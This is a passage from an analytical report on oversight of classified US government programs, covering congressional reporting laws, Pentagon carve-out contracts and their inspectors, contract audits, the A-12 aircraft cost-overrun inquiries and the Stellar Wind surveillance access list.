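| Section 119 | Pentagon SAPs | Defense committees | Notice, then 30 days | Secretary can limit reports to committee leaders |
| Section 3091a | CAPs | Intelligence and Appropriations committees; four congressional leaders | Notice, with no wait | None |
| Section 3348 | Other departments' SAPs | Committees with jurisdiction over the department; one general oversight committee in each chamber; four congressional leaders | Notice, then 30 days | Department head can omit information from a report but must still give it to the same recipients |
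| Section 3348a | Sensitive programs elsewhere, including ones the President directs | Four congressional leaders | Notice, then 30 days; a briefing before any spending | None |

A department that uses the waiver in section 3348 to leave something out of a report must still provide it to the same people. The waiver therefore seems almost pointless, though it may let officials convey a very sensitive detail in person instead of in writing. Until 2018 the law required departments to send the reports to "Congress", without naming any committees. Amendments that year named the committees, so a department can no longer choose a convenient recipient and claim to have told Congress.

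Section 3348a requires yearly reports with much the same contents as the Pentagon's old ones. It would cover a secret program that the National Security Council's staff ran from the White House, whether the work involved surveillance or AI. The text doesn't explain why Congress wanted it, but the drafters were evidently thinking of officials who might avoid the SAP label, because it covers any "similar sensitive program established anywhere in the Federal Government". Presidents have directed such programs before. The best-known example is Stellar Wind, the NSA surveillance program that began after the September 11 attacks.

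Only four people receive the information. They have the same strengths and weaknesses as the committee leaders who hear about waived SAPs, except that they are probably even busier. Section 3348a does not provide for staff to help them or for passing the information to a committee that could study it.

Enforcement would also be difficult. The spending bar should make a budget officer hesitate to pay for a program that no one has briefed to the four leaders. But if officials ignored the bar, the leaders, who are best placed to complain, wouldn't know about the program.

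### Programs that fall between the laws

Section 3091a defines a CAP as a program created or managed under Directive 906 or its successor. The executive branch writes that directive, so it has considerable control over what the law covers. The House committee's 2021 draft would have covered any SAP that related to intelligence or received money from either intelligence budget, so officials could not have avoided the law by choosing a different label.

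If a President ordered the NSA to run HALYARD outside the directive, with a list of approved names kept at the White House, HALYARD would not be a CAP, so section 3091a would not apply. On a plain reading, neither would section 3348a, the 2022 law that seems to have been written for programs like Stellar Wind. Its definition of a program includes ones that the President directs, but it requires reports only from parts of the government that the other laws leave out, and it expressly excludes the intelligence agencies.

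If White House staff helped to run HALYARD, though, their office might count as the body that has to report. The general duty in section 3092 to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" would also apply to the NSA, whatever officials called the program. But that duty is subject to the "due regard" qualification, carries no bar on spending, and doesn't require a list of compartments that a staff member could check. The gap looks more like a drafting mistake than a choice, but a government lawyer who wanted to keep the program secret could use it.

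The directive may also change. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list that includes Directive 906, carries a notice that the intelligence agencies' policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction". A new version could keep the present rules or narrow the class of programs that count as CAPs. If it narrowed the class, section 3091a would cover fewer programs unless Congress changed the definition.

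The directive deliberately excludes covert action, meaning secret operations abroad in which the US government hides its role, so the Director's registry and yearly revalidation don't apply to it. Covert action falls under a separate law, section 3093. In extraordinary circumstances, that law lets the President limit notice to eight members of Congress: the four congressional leaders and the chairs and ranking members of the intelligence committees.

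Officials can group related programs, including those of the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, into a "portfolio" so that the same people have access to all of them. According to *ICPG 906.1*, ODNI's guidance on portfolios, a joint portfolio with a department that has SAPs operates under a memorandum of agreement. On the intelligence side, the principal deputy approves joint portfolios with the Pentagon. If HALYARD and LANTERN were in one portfolio, an analyst could compare HALYARD's signals with LANTERN's readings.

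Few legislators could do the same. The intelligence committees would get briefings on HALYARD, and the armed services committees would get notices about LANTERN. Only the Appropriations Committees receive information under both laws, and if LANTERN were waived, most of their members would see only HALYARD. The House committee's draft would have required the Secretary of Defense to send the intelligence committees copies of reports on SAPs related to intelligence. Section 3091a does not include this requirement, so the intelligence committees must rely on the Pentagon's own instruction and the general duty to keep them informed.

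## Contracts removed from the Pentagon's security inspectors

Companies do much of the work on secret weapons. If a contractor in California builds the LANTERN sensor, it keeps the drawings, test results and prototypes in its buildings, and the government has to check that it guards them properly. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) normally does these inspections, but under a carve-out the Navy does them instead. By the end of July 2029, every part of the Pentagon that still uses DCSA for SAP contracts must also take over the inspections.

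### What DCSA does at a company

DCSA decides whether a company may handle classified information and then keeps checking on it. It oversees an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts, at more than 12,500 facilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). During a security review, a DCSA representative checks whether the facility follows the government's security rules for contractors (32 CFR part 117). Other specialists examine the computers that process classified information. The company must also have a program for spotting employees who might misuse their access. If DCSA finds serious weaknesses, the facility can lose its clearance.

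DCSA carried out more than 4,600 of these reviews in fiscal year 2025. It recorded 815 security violations, including "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. More than 1,000 known weaknesses at contractors' sites were still unresolved.

### What a carve-out changes

Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), the component responsible for a SAP (the Navy, in LANTERN's case) starts the process of replacing DCSA. It must notify DCSA of the areas DCSA may no longer inspect, which is a weaker requirement than asking permission.

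DCSA still oversees ordinary classified work under the same contract, investigates the backgrounds of people who need clearances, and trains SAP security staff. Two sets of government inspectors could therefore visit LANTERN's contractor, with DCSA checking the ordinary Secret files and the Navy checking the sensor laboratory.

The Navy's own special access office appoints the inspectors for the laboratory. They must inspect at least every two years and can come without notice. They look at security management, the vetting of staff, document records, physical security, cybersecurity and training. The contractor must also inspect itself every year. An unsatisfactory rating shuts down the affected part of the operation until the contractor fixes the problem. The manual also forbids officials to relabel a failing inspection as an informal "staff assistance visit" to keep the findings off the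 record.

The rating is a weaker part of the oversight because the program's security manager or security officer, who decides it, also oversees the program's security. A bad rating for the contractor may therefore reflect badly on that official. A contractor that wants to keep working despite an unsatisfactory rating sends its request through the same official to the Navy's special access office.

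The Navy's two-year limit is also longer than the 12 or 18 months that department guidance generally sets between DCSA reviews. But DCSA doesn't seem to meet that schedule everywhere. At 4,600 reviews a year, it would take about 2.7 years to visit 12,500 facilities once each, though some hold no classified material and probably need fewer visits. If the Navy kept strictly to its limit, it might inspect LANTERN's contractor about as often as DCSA would have.

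DCSA still hosts the SAP inspection checklists on its website but can't edit them. DCSA's *Special Access Programs & Templates* directs questions about them to the special access offices.

### What auditors found in the 1980s

Before 1965 each military service ran its own security system for contractors, and a company with several customers could face several sets of rules. The Pentagon then gave nearly all the inspections to one agency, but let the services keep inspecting contractors on a small number of especially sensitive programs. GAO's *Information Security* (1986) traces carve-outs to this exception.

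GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) reports that the Defense Investigative Service, which did DCSA's job at the time, counted 63 carve-out contracts in 1971 and 1,061 in 1987. But GAO had estimated in 1983 that there were probably several thousand, and in 1986 it believed the number was still rising fast. The two offices may have counted different things, and it is also quite possible that nobody had told the inspectors about some contracts.

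The 1983 estimate comes from GAO's *Further Improvements Needed in Department of Defense Oversight of Special Access (Carve-Out) Contracts* (1983). GAO staff visited 40 contractors and 20 Pentagon offices and installations in five states. According to a GAO summary of the findings, some contracts had carve-outs for reasons other than security, and nobody was inspecting some of the other carve-out contracts, since a contract could be taken off one inspector's list without being added to another's.

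GAO recommended that the military services list their carve-out contracts every year and reconsider the long-running ones, and the Pentagon made that change. But it refused to let the Defense Investigative Service inspect the contracts. Its main reasons were that the agency didn't have enough staff, that a program's own security officer knew the work better, and that admitting the inspectors would give too many people access. The Pentagon instead told the military services to inspect their own carve-outs twice a year.

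In 1986 some Lockheed employees told a House subcommittee they were worried about the company's document security. The subcommittee asked GAO to investigate a large SAP at one of Lockheed's California plants. Lockheed held about 40,000 Secret and Top Secret items for the program, spread over 53 control stations. A full inventory found 1,460 discrepancies, such as documents that weren't at their recorded station. By July 19 Lockheed had finished investigating 235 of these. It had accounted for 224 documents, it said employees had destroyed seven more by mistake, and it couldn't find the other four. GAO also saw forms in which employees certified that they had witnessed the destruction of documents that still existed.

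Lockheed's ordinary classified programs had much the same formal system for controlling documents, and it seemed to work there. Staff counted their documents before each of the Defense Investigative Service's twice-yearly visits, and security staff told GAO they took extra care so that the Service would have no reason to write a bad report. On the SAP, the Pentagon's program office had made no periodic inspections of the document system, despite the new rule. Its security representative at the plant had little experience with document security and too much other work. GAO thought it inconsistent to create a SAP for security reasons and then protect its documents less well than ordinary classified ones.

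This is probably the best evidence against carve-outs, because both sets of programs belonged to one company but had different inspectors. However, it covers only that company, and GAO didn't know whether the plant was typical. GAO tested the ordinary programs lightly, and no rule had required Lockheed to keep a document control system for these SAPs before 1980, so some of the trouble may have come from a late start. The Pentagon and Lockheed said that, as far as they knew, none of the missing documents had reached anyone who shouldn't have them.

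In 1989, GAO examined about 30 SAPs for developing and buying weapons and technology. By then, eight Pentagon audit and inspection agencies were reviewing SAPs, up from two in 1978. The Army had given all its SAP inspections to the Defense Investigative Service in 1987. The Air Force and the Navy generally had not, although Pentagon review groups had recommended a larger role for that agency in 1984 and 1985. The Air Force and the Navy also failed to send regular yearly reports on program security and audits to the official who needed them to oversee SAP security. Auditors had trouble getting access to programs in time.

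GAO described its sample as generally representative, but it could sample only the programs it knew about, which would have excluded any that offices had failed to report. Offices that don't report their programs may well neglect other rules too, so the sample probably made compliance look somewhat better than it was. The same limit applies to any audit of SAPs.

### Who checks the bills

A carve-out removes DCSA but not the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), a separate agency that checks what companies charge. DCAA's auditors would check whether LANTERN's engineers had worked the hours on their time sheets and whether the sonar parts on an invoice had arrived. DCAA's Field Detachment audits SAP contracts and had about 450 people in late 2015. The agency still listed a Field Detachment for classified work in its account of fiscal year 2024.

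These auditors need access to the program too. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 directive, SAPCO's director runs a special process for DCAA audits and some other specialized jobs, including polygraph examinations. The process gives people the information they need for the task and limits the need for detailed briefings. For example, an auditor might learn that the Navy had paid for 900 hours of testing in a water tank, and compare the bill with the time sheets, without learning what was being tested.

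That compromise is sensible and should catch a company that bills for work it never did. But an auditor who doesn't know what the test was for can't easily tell whether it should have taken 900 hours or 90. Detecting that kind of waste requires a cost analyst who understands the technology, and on the Navy's A-12 aircraft program, those analysts were denied access.

The process also depends on somebody telling the auditors that a contract exists. In a review requested by SAPCO, the DoD Inspector General (2017) found that the Field Detachment mostly relied on its customers, the program offices, to tell it about SAP contracts. It typically heard about one when a customer wanted a service, such as approval of a bill. Some customers had not been forthcoming, and in some cases contracting officers approved the bills without sending them to the auditors. Staff had come across other SAPs during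 routine checks of contractors' labor costs. The detachment's director couldn't guarantee that it knew about every SAP contract, and neither she nor the other leaders had the access they needed to find out.

Even when the auditors knew about a SAP, they couldn't always audit it properly. On one program, only one auditor had access, so no supervisor could review the work. The detachment had also lost its classified computer system in August 2014, when the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, withdrew approval for it. More than two years later the system had not been replaced, and staff had withdrawn some requests for classified assignments because they would have had to do the work by hand.

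DCAA's director disputed much of this. She said that contracting officers had to notify DCAA of new contracts, that her staff had many other ways to find SAP work, and that if a supervisor lacked access, someone else with access supervised the audit. The DoD Inspector General answered that the notification rule didn't require anyone to mention that a contract involved a SAP, and that the program with the single auditor had no other supervisor with access. The Inspector General's case was stronger on these two points.

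The director also used the annual SAP report to Congress to find SAP work. If the Pentagon stopped sending the report once the law no longer required it, the auditors have lost one of the few lists of programs they could get without a customer coming forward.

The Inspector General recommended that a small group of the detachment's leaders get access to SAPs so that they could plan the audits. DCAA refused, saying that SAPCO and the National Reconnaissance Office wanted fewer people to have access. But nobody can choose which programs to audit without knowing which ones exist, and that need seems to justify giving a few leaders access.

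People who want to keep auditors out often argue that every overseer is another possible leak, and the review also contains good evidence for their side. The Field Detachment didn't know which of its people had access to which SAPs. Some former employees had never gone through the formal procedure that ends access. In a sample of staff records for 2016, nobody had completed the mandatory yearly SAP training.

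Outsiders have trouble following what happened next because the Pentagon restricts many of its audits. The public copy of the 2017 review has many deletions. An earlier report on the same subject, the DoD Inspector General's *Followup Evaluation of the Defense Contract Audit Agency Support to Special Access* (1997), is marked For Official Use Only. In 2019 a private researcher filed a Freedom of Information Act request for a newer evaluation by the DoD Inspector General (2019). That evaluation covered the industrial security program for SAPs, so it is directly relevant to carve-outs.

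### The 2029 handover

The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction makes carve-outs, previously the exception, the standard arrangement. Every component that still uses DCSA to oversee SAP contractors must name another security office and complete the change by July 2029 (the manual gives July 31). The new oversight must at least match the standards and frequency in part 117, which DCSA also uses. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the instruction, and so in effect approved all the remaining carve-outs. An AI company that took a SAP contract would come under the same rules.

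The instruction announces the phase-out in a single sentence, which cites "the carve-out provision" of Instruction 5220.31, the Pentagon's rules for industrial security, and gives no reason. Under the manual, DCSA keeps its ordinary classified work with contractors, though the sentence read alone could suggest that it is giving up all its contractor work. The most likely motive is tidiness, since the Air Force and the Navy were already handling most of their SAP inspections themselves in the 1980s. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published how many contracts have moved so far, and the plan has drawn little public criticism.

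The Pentagon's old arguments for carve-outs still have some force. A Navy inspector who understands LANTERN will know that an unmarked metal housing on a shelf gives away the sensor's range, which a visitor from DCSA could easily miss. DCSA is also stretched. It had 329 industrial security staff in the field in fiscal year 2025, and participants in all 12 focus groups that GAO held with DCSA's regional staff complained that a center meant to relieve their workload didn't have enough people. The services' inspectors also have much clearer duties than in 1986, with fixed inspection intervals, ratings and the power to stop work.

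The argument about numbers is weaker. DCSA could inspect LANTERN with two or three people read in to the program, which may already have hundreds on its access list. The Lockheed case suggests that excluding inspectors can create more risk than the small amount they would add.

The main objection is that the Navy will police a program it wants. Its special access office, which does the inspecting, and LANTERN's program office both belong to a service that needs the sensor on time and has to defend its budget, whereas DCSA does not have to deliver a sensor. The two Navy offices are separate, and the inspectors may be willing to fail a contractor. But a shutdown over missing documents would delay the tests and embarrass the Navy, while a lenient rating would probably never be discovered.

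The Pentagon will also lose a useful comparison between a contractor's SAPs and its ordinary programs. GAO could see how bad things were on Lockheed's SAP partly because it looked at both. After 2029, DCSA will inspect the ordinary programs and the services will inspect the SAPs. The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, who supervises DCSA, will still oversee how the services protect their SAPs, and could send a few DCSA inspectors on some of the Navy's visits.

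## The A-12 inquiries: a failing aircraft program that cost analysts could not see

The A-12 Avenger II was a stealth attack aircraft meant to replace the A-6 Intruder on Navy carriers. Its development was a special access program from the beginning. The Navy cancelled the development contract in January 1991, after the government had spent almost $2.7 billion without receiving an aircraft. A carve-out excludes security inspectors, but the A-12's access rules also excluded the Pentagon's senior cost analysts, whose job was to notice when a contract was likely to run into trouble.

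Weeks before the program collapsed, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney had assured Congress that it was healthy. Several teams of investigators therefore set out to learn who had known what, and when.

### The contract

The Navy signed the contract in January 1988 with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, which agreed to split the work and any profit or loss about equally. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the target price was $4.4 billion and the ceiling was $4.8 billion. The government would pay 60 percent of the extra cost between those figures, and the companies would pay the other 40 percent and everything above the ceiling. The companies would deliver eight aircraft for flight tests and five for ground tests, with a first flight in June 1990.

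Under the contract, the two companies had to pay for any overrun above the ceiling. But they were losing so much money that in late June 1990 their chief executives asked the Navy to take responsibility for all costs over the ceiling.

The aircraft was hard to build. Its structure relied on advanced composite materials, and neither company had enough experience with them, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). The companies allowed nine months to get from design to assembly, when 14 was normal. They were also rivals for the Air Force's next fighter, so they were reluctant to share technology. By the end, the A-12 was about 8,000 pounds overweight.

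### How an analyst projects the final cost

Every month the contractors reported what they had spent and what the work completed so far had been budgeted to cost. An analyst divides the budgeted cost by the actual cost to measure efficiency. If work budgeted at $77 million cost $100 million, the result is 0.77, so each dollar bought 77 cents' worth of planned work. The analyst then assumes an efficiency for the remaining work and calculates what it will cost.

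In *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, the accounting scholar Christensen reports that the A-12 contract was 37 percent complete in April 1990, with an efficiency of 0.77. By December the efficiency to date was 0.71, and the Navy assumed only 0.44 for the rest of the work. The table applies these numbers to a budget of $3.98 billion, the contract's target cost before profit. The later column is approximate because it uses the 47 percent completion that Christensen gives for September.

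| | April 1990 | Late 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work finished | 37% | 47% |
| Budgeted value of finished work | $1.47 billion | $1.87 billion |
| Efficiency so far | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Money spent | $1.91 billion | $2.64 billion |
| Budgeted value of remaining work | $2.51 billion | $2.11 billion |
| Efficiency assumed for remaining work | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Cost of remaining work | $3.26 billion | $4.80 billion |
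| Projected final cost | $5.17 billion | $7.43 billion |

Even if efficiency had stopped falling in April, the contract would have ended about $400 million above its ceiling. But the contractors were forecasting that they would finish $354 million over budget and under the ceiling, when they were already $459 million over budget. To meet their forecast, they had to get about $1.04 of planned work out of every remaining dollar, after averaging 77 cents until then.

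Such recoveries are rare. Christensen studied 64 completed defense contracts and found that the final overrun was very likely to be larger than the overrun partway through. Pentagon analysts had seen the same pattern in more than 500 contracts. Anyone who knew this and could read the A-12's reports had good reason to doubt the contractors.

The late 1990 projection comes close to the Navy's official estimate of $7.5 billion. The contractors' estimate was still about $5.4 billion, while another group of Pentagon analysts estimated $10.6 billion, including the government's costs. When the program ended, Cheney complained that nobody could tell him exactly how much more it would cost.

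### Who saw the overrun coming

In July 1989, a cost analyst at the Naval Air Systems Command gave more weight to the contractors' recent work and projected a cost about $200 million above the ceiling. She put the projection in a footnote to her monthly summary. The program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, used a lower estimate in his reports that November and the following February.

The Pentagon Comptroller's staff were more pessimistic. In October 1989 they circulated a draft budget decision that projected a one-year delay and a cost $500 million over the ceiling. The Secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, disagreed, and the Comptroller's office withdrew the draft before it reached the Deputy Secretary.

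Serious technical problems had also turned up in a design review in August. The Navy accepted the review in December even though the contractors hadn't finished the work, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992).

Gary Christle's cost management staff, who worked for Betti, were best placed to judge all this. They routinely projected the final cost of large defense contracts and often found trouble before the armed services reported it. Christle's colleague Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, recalls that their office could not do this for the A-12 because the program was so highly classified. The Navy was already sending the contractors' monthly reports to the Secretary of Defense's office every quarter, but officials there kept them under special access rules, so Christle needed only permission to read them.

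He got permission because Cheney had ordered a review of four major aircraft, including the A-12, in December 1989, as the Soviet threat receded. Betti's deputy, Donald Yockey, wanted to know the cost and schedule of each aircraft, and arranged access for Christle's office on March 26, 1990. One of its analysts was read in that day and told Christle that the contract was a disaster. Christle went through the security briefings himself and checked the figures. Within a day or two, he concluded that the contract would finish at least $1 billion above the ceiling.

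That is much worse than the $400 million overrun from the April calculation. Christle had compared the A-12 with earlier aircraft at the same stage, and probably expected its efficiency to fall further. His figure implied an average efficiency of about 0.65 on the remaining work, and the program soon fell well below that.

### How the warning stalled

Christle briefed Elberfeld on March 29. Navy officials found the presentation "compelling", by Abba's account, but pointed out that Christle had only just gained access and didn't know the program in detail. Betti heard the estimate on April 4. The next day, Christle's immediate superior mentioned it at a briefing for Cheney, where nobody discussed it at length.

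Betti then asked the contractors. On April 13 the head of General Dynamics told him that the contract would still finish within the ceiling, according to the Beach inquiry, which the Navy ordered that summer. The executive admitted to the investigators that he had privately thought it might go $100 million to $300 million over, but Abba recalls that the executive gave Betti this range on the call. McDonnell Douglas also expected to stay under the ceiling. On April 17 Betti wrote to Cheney that the A-12 was the only one of the four aircraft with a cost or schedule risk, but he left out his own staff's conclusions.

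Cheney testified to Congress on April 26. He cut the planned purchase from 858 aircraft to 620, but said the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and the companies would finish development within the ceiling. Elberfeld later told his superiors that the contractors had acknowledged being "at or over ceiling" on April 25. But he told investigators in a written statement that the contractors had first admitted on May 4 that there was a strong likelihood of an overrun.

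Even then the news moved slowly. Rear Admiral John Calvert, who supervised Elberfeld, was reluctant to take a problem to the Navy's head of acquisition, Gerald Cann, without a solution, because Cann might choose one that Calvert didn't like. Elberfeld cut his briefing to a two-page paper, and somebody then cut it to one page. Calvert told him not to bring even the one-page version to a meeting with Cann about buying the first six production aircraft. Elberfeld attended and kept quiet, and on May 31 the Navy committed to buying them for about $1.2 billion.

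On June 1 the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would slip again and that the aircraft would miss some of its performance requirements. They also expected to exceed the ceiling by more than they could afford. In January 1991 Cheney refused to bail them out, and the Navy cancelled the contract on January 7.

GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991) reports that the government paid $1.33 billion for six design and management reviews, with supporting data that helped fill about 125 file drawers. Another $1.35 billion went to unfinished work, which the Navy thought was no longer worth that much because most of it was useless for any other aircraft.

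FAS's *A-12 Avenger II* reports that the contractors sued and a court awarded them $1.2 billion, but an appeals court overturned the award and the trial judge reversed himself in 2001. The case later reached the Supreme Court, and the parties settled in 2014.

### What the investigators found

Chester Paul Beach, the Navy's second-ranking lawyer, led the main inquiry. His team spent several weeks in mid-1990 taking sworn testimony from contractors, auditors, program office staff and top Pentagon officials. It also examined the cost reports and compared the A-12 with more than 400 programs completed since 1977, according to Christensen and Templin's *EAC Evaluation Methods* (2002).

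The Beach inquiry found that officials could have identified the problems by using the existing controls properly. The contractors should have reported their rising costs during Cheney's review. Elberfeld had misjudged the risk, his superiors had supervised the contract badly, and Calvert had failed to keep Cann fully informed. The Secretary of the Navy censured and reassigned two officers and asked a third to retire early.

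The inquiry was thorough, but it wasn't fully independent. Betti put Christle and two other members of his own staff on Beach's team, and Christle drafted the recommendations on cost control. The team concluded that Betti had acted appropriately.

In a November 1990 letter to Representative Andy Ireland, the Department of Defense Inspector General accepted Beach's account but concluded that Betti had not been skeptical enough and should have made the Navy or the contractors show what was wrong with Christle's figures. The investigators had interviewed Betti, his staff and other Pentagon cost analysts, and found no evidence that anyone in the Secretary's office had deliberately suppressed the estimate. Betti resigned that December.

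The letter also describes a visit by Pentagon cost analysts to General Dynamics' plant in Fort Worth in January 1990. Security rules required the analysts to hand their notes to the company for a classification review before they left, and one set then disappeared. The company later decided that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. Investigators didn't establish that anyone had lost them on purpose, but they questioned any procedure that gives a contractor control of its overseers' notes.

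A separate team from the same office produced report 91-059, on the contract itself. Between October 1990 and January 1991 it visited both companies' plants, the program office and the government's offices at the plants. Because Congress wanted a quick answer, the team didn't check the contractors' computer data and relied on Navy reviews that had found the companies' cost systems sound. It considered the contractors to be in default and supported cancellation. Its report also describes how the contractors had claimed payments based on cost estimates that were too low. DCAA, the contract audit agency, calculated that this had led to overpayments of $227 million, but its resident auditors had earlier neglected essential checks at both plants.

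Congress received poor information throughout. GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990) drew on interviews with officials and documents at the Pentagon and both contractors. The Defense Department sent Congress its regular status report on April 25, 1990, the day before Cheney testified. That report still listed 858 aircraft and a first flight that June. The next one arrived on October 29, the day after Congress adjourned and several days after both chambers passed the defense spending bill. Legislators can be legally entitled to a program's estimated cost and still get a wrong number from officials who believe their own forecast.

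### How much did secrecy matter?

The main evidence for blaming secrecy is the timing. Christle's office took a day or two to find a problem that the Navy's analyst had seen eight months earlier in the same kind of data. If Christle's staff had been reading the reports all along, they would probably have raised the alarm in the second half of 1989, before Cheney's review began.

Late access also made the warning easier to dismiss. Betti told investigators that Christle was "very knowledgeable" but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. The Air & Space Forces Association lists excessive secrecy among four main causes of the failure. It says secrecy kept some of Cheney's and the Navy Secretary's staff away from the program and led people to share information orally instead of in writing.

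But secrecy can't explain what officials did with the warnings they received. Elberfeld, Calvert and Betti all had access to the program. The Comptroller's staff knew enough to project an overrun in October 1989, but their draft went no further because senior officials disagreed with it. Cheney heard the $1 billion figure three weeks before he testified. An earlier warning from Christle might well have met the same response as the Comptroller's.

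The fixed price gave the contractors a reason to hide bad news. They depended on regular payments from the Navy, which would shrink as soon as anyone officially forecast a cost above the ceiling. Elberfeld also warned that renegotiating the contract could expose the Navy to legal claims. However, *An analysis of cost overruns in the development of the Navy's A-12* (McKsymick, 1995) compared the program with 58 other development contracts and found no difference in overruns between fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts. McKsymick concluded that nobody had proved the fixed price contributed to the failure. The comparison is decent evidence that fixed prices don't generally produce larger overruns, but it doesn't settle whether the A-12's fixed price made people less honest about an overrun they already had.

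Optimism was common on other programs too. Christensen (1994), in *Cost overrun optimism*, found that contractors and government officials underestimated final overruns throughout the contracts he studied, regardless of contract type or military service. Beach blamed an "abiding cultural problem" across the services. The A-12's estimates would therefore probably have been optimistic even if the program had been unclassified.

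Career incentives also discouraged candor. An officer who admits that a program is failing may lose the program and a promotion, whereas one who stays hopeful may have moved to another job before the failure becomes clear. GAO's *Lasting Change in Weapons Acquisition* argues that the Pentagon must reward candor about costs and risks if it wants more of it. The personnel decisions over the A-12 sent a mixed message. Elberfeld lost his post but stayed on the promotion list for admiral, while Betti, who by Abba's account had done more than any predecessor to make managers care about costs, lost his job.

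McKsymick found that the A-12's overrun exceeded those of 97 percent of the other programs he examined, so it was not an ordinary overrun that happened to attract attention. Secrecy may have contributed to its size by letting problems grow unchecked, but so did the difficult composites, the excess weight and a schedule that was never realistic. An outside analyst could have exposed those problems sooner, but the aircraft would have been just as hard to build.

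Secrecy may also have made the other pressures worse. On an open program, an official who hides an estimate has to worry that a reporter or a legislator's aide will find it. Abba mentions Ernest Fitzgerald, who became famous for exposing cost problems on the C-5 transport aircraft with the same type of data. An analyst who did that with the A-12's classified reports would have risked prosecution. Christle probably wouldn't have tried, since he never went outside official channels, but Betti and the Navy had less reason to fear that anyone else would.

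Secrecy probably delayed warning to the Pentagon by several months and made Christle somewhat less credible. It helped cause the late discovery, but optimism and career incentives better explain what happened after March 1990. Abba attributes the final failure to Betti, who had the information and didn't act on it. He does so even though he was Christle's friend and colleague and later an expert witness for the government, and so might be expected to stress his office's exclusion.

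### What one inquiry into a failure can prove

Beach could establish the sequence of events because he had the cost reports and could question under oath the people who had read them. His inquiry shows that a secret program's own data can show a large overrun while senior officials tell Congress that all is well. It also shows that one competent outsider with access can expose the problem quickly, but that this may not be enough.

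The Navy's inquiry can't show how often this kind of failure happens, because the Navy ordered it only after the contractors admitted to an overrun they couldn't afford. If the overrun had been $200 million, they might have absorbed it, and nobody would have asked why no one acted on the Navy analyst's footnote. Other secret aircraft programs succeeded, so the access rules alone don't explain why the A-12 failed.

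The evidence on whether the scandal changed behavior is also mixed. Christensen and Templin examined 240 defense contracts and found that in those begun after 1991, efficiency no longer worsened significantly, on average, after the early stages. But the final overruns on those contracts weren't significantly smaller than on contracts from before the cancellation, and the study compared time periods without testing the effect of secrecy. Measuring that effect would require comparing secret and open programs of similar difficulty, and recording when each program's overrun first appeared in the data and when officials acted on it.

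## The Stellar Wind inspectors general report: surveillance that most government lawyers could not review

Stellar Wind was the NSA surveillance program that President George W. Bush created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its access rules kept out most of the lawyers who would normally have judged whether it was legal, just as the A-12's rules kept out cost analysts. For the program's first 19 months, a single Justice Department lawyer wrote the opinions defending it. When other lawyers read those opinions, they found mistakes that brought leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI close to resigning.

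Most public knowledge of these events comes from an inquiry that Congress ordered in 2008. The public version was the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Inspectors General of the agencies involved (DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI). The government released the longer classified volumes in 2015, with many deletions. One of them, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), describes in detail how the access list worked.

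### What the President authorized

On October 4, 2001, Bush signed a Top Secret order that let the NSA collect three kinds of information inside the United States without a court's permission. The NSA could listen to phone calls and read emails if there was probable cause to believe that one of the people involved was engaged in international terrorism. It could also collect phone records and email records, known as metadata. A phone record gave the two numbers and the date, time and length of the call. An email record gave the addresses and the time it was sent, but not the subject line or the text.

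The NSA collected these records in bulk. Suppose a man in Detroit phoned his cousin in Karachi. The NSA could store the record of the call even if nobody suspected either of them. If analysts later linked the cousin's number to al-Qaeda, they could search the records for the man's other contacts and pass his number to the FBI as a lead. In 2006 the NSA estimated that its analysts would see only about one in every four million of the phone records it held.

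The first order also allowed the NSA to listen to calls that took place entirely within the United States. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, didn't realize this until David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, mentioned it while they were discussing the renewal. Hayden said he didn't want the power, because the NSA was a foreign intelligence agency and its equipment wasn't set up for domestic calls. Addington, who had drafted the order, took it out of the next version. Hayden was the only person from the NSA who had helped with the first order, as a technical adviser, and one of his lawyers might well have spotted the problem if they had reviewed it.

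The main legal obstacle was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). It generally required the government to get an order from a special court before tapping a line inside the country to collect calls to or from people there. The government had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group, or an agent of one, and that the target was using the particular phone or email account. The law allowed surveillance without an order for 72 hours in an emergency if the Attorney General approved, and for 15 days after Congress declared war. Anyone who carried out such surveillance for the government without statutory authority could face criminal penalties. The program also had to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

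Bush relied instead on his constitutional power as commander in chief and on the resolution of September 18, 2001, in which Congress authorized military force against those responsible for the attacks. He signed 43 of these orders, usually one every 30 to 60 days, and the last expired in February 2007.

Each renewal came with a memo about the terrorist threat. The CIA analysts who wrote the first ones didn't know about the program or how the White House would use their work. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph recommending the surveillance. He recalled that either Addington or Alberto Gonzales, the White House Counsel, had originally given him the paragraph. If a draft didn't make a compelling case, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more threat information. Intelligence staff came to call these documents the "scary memos". The threat was real, and the inspectors found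 that the later memos rested on sound intelligence. But because weak drafts were sent back to be strengthened, the process was unlikely to produce a recommendation to stop the surveillance.

### Who controlled the list

Gonzales told investigators that the President personally decided whether to admit anyone who wasn't involved in running the program. The NSA could admit its own operational staff and those of the CIA and the FBI. But Hayden needed White House approval to admit legislators, judges and even his own inspector general.

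| Body | First people admitted | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | The general counsel on October 4, 2001; 80 to 90 people at Hayden's first briefing | The inspector general and some of his staff, from August 2002 |
| FBI | Director Robert Mueller and his chief of staff, Daniel Levin, in late September 2001 | Analysts and agents, including a team that worked at the NSA |
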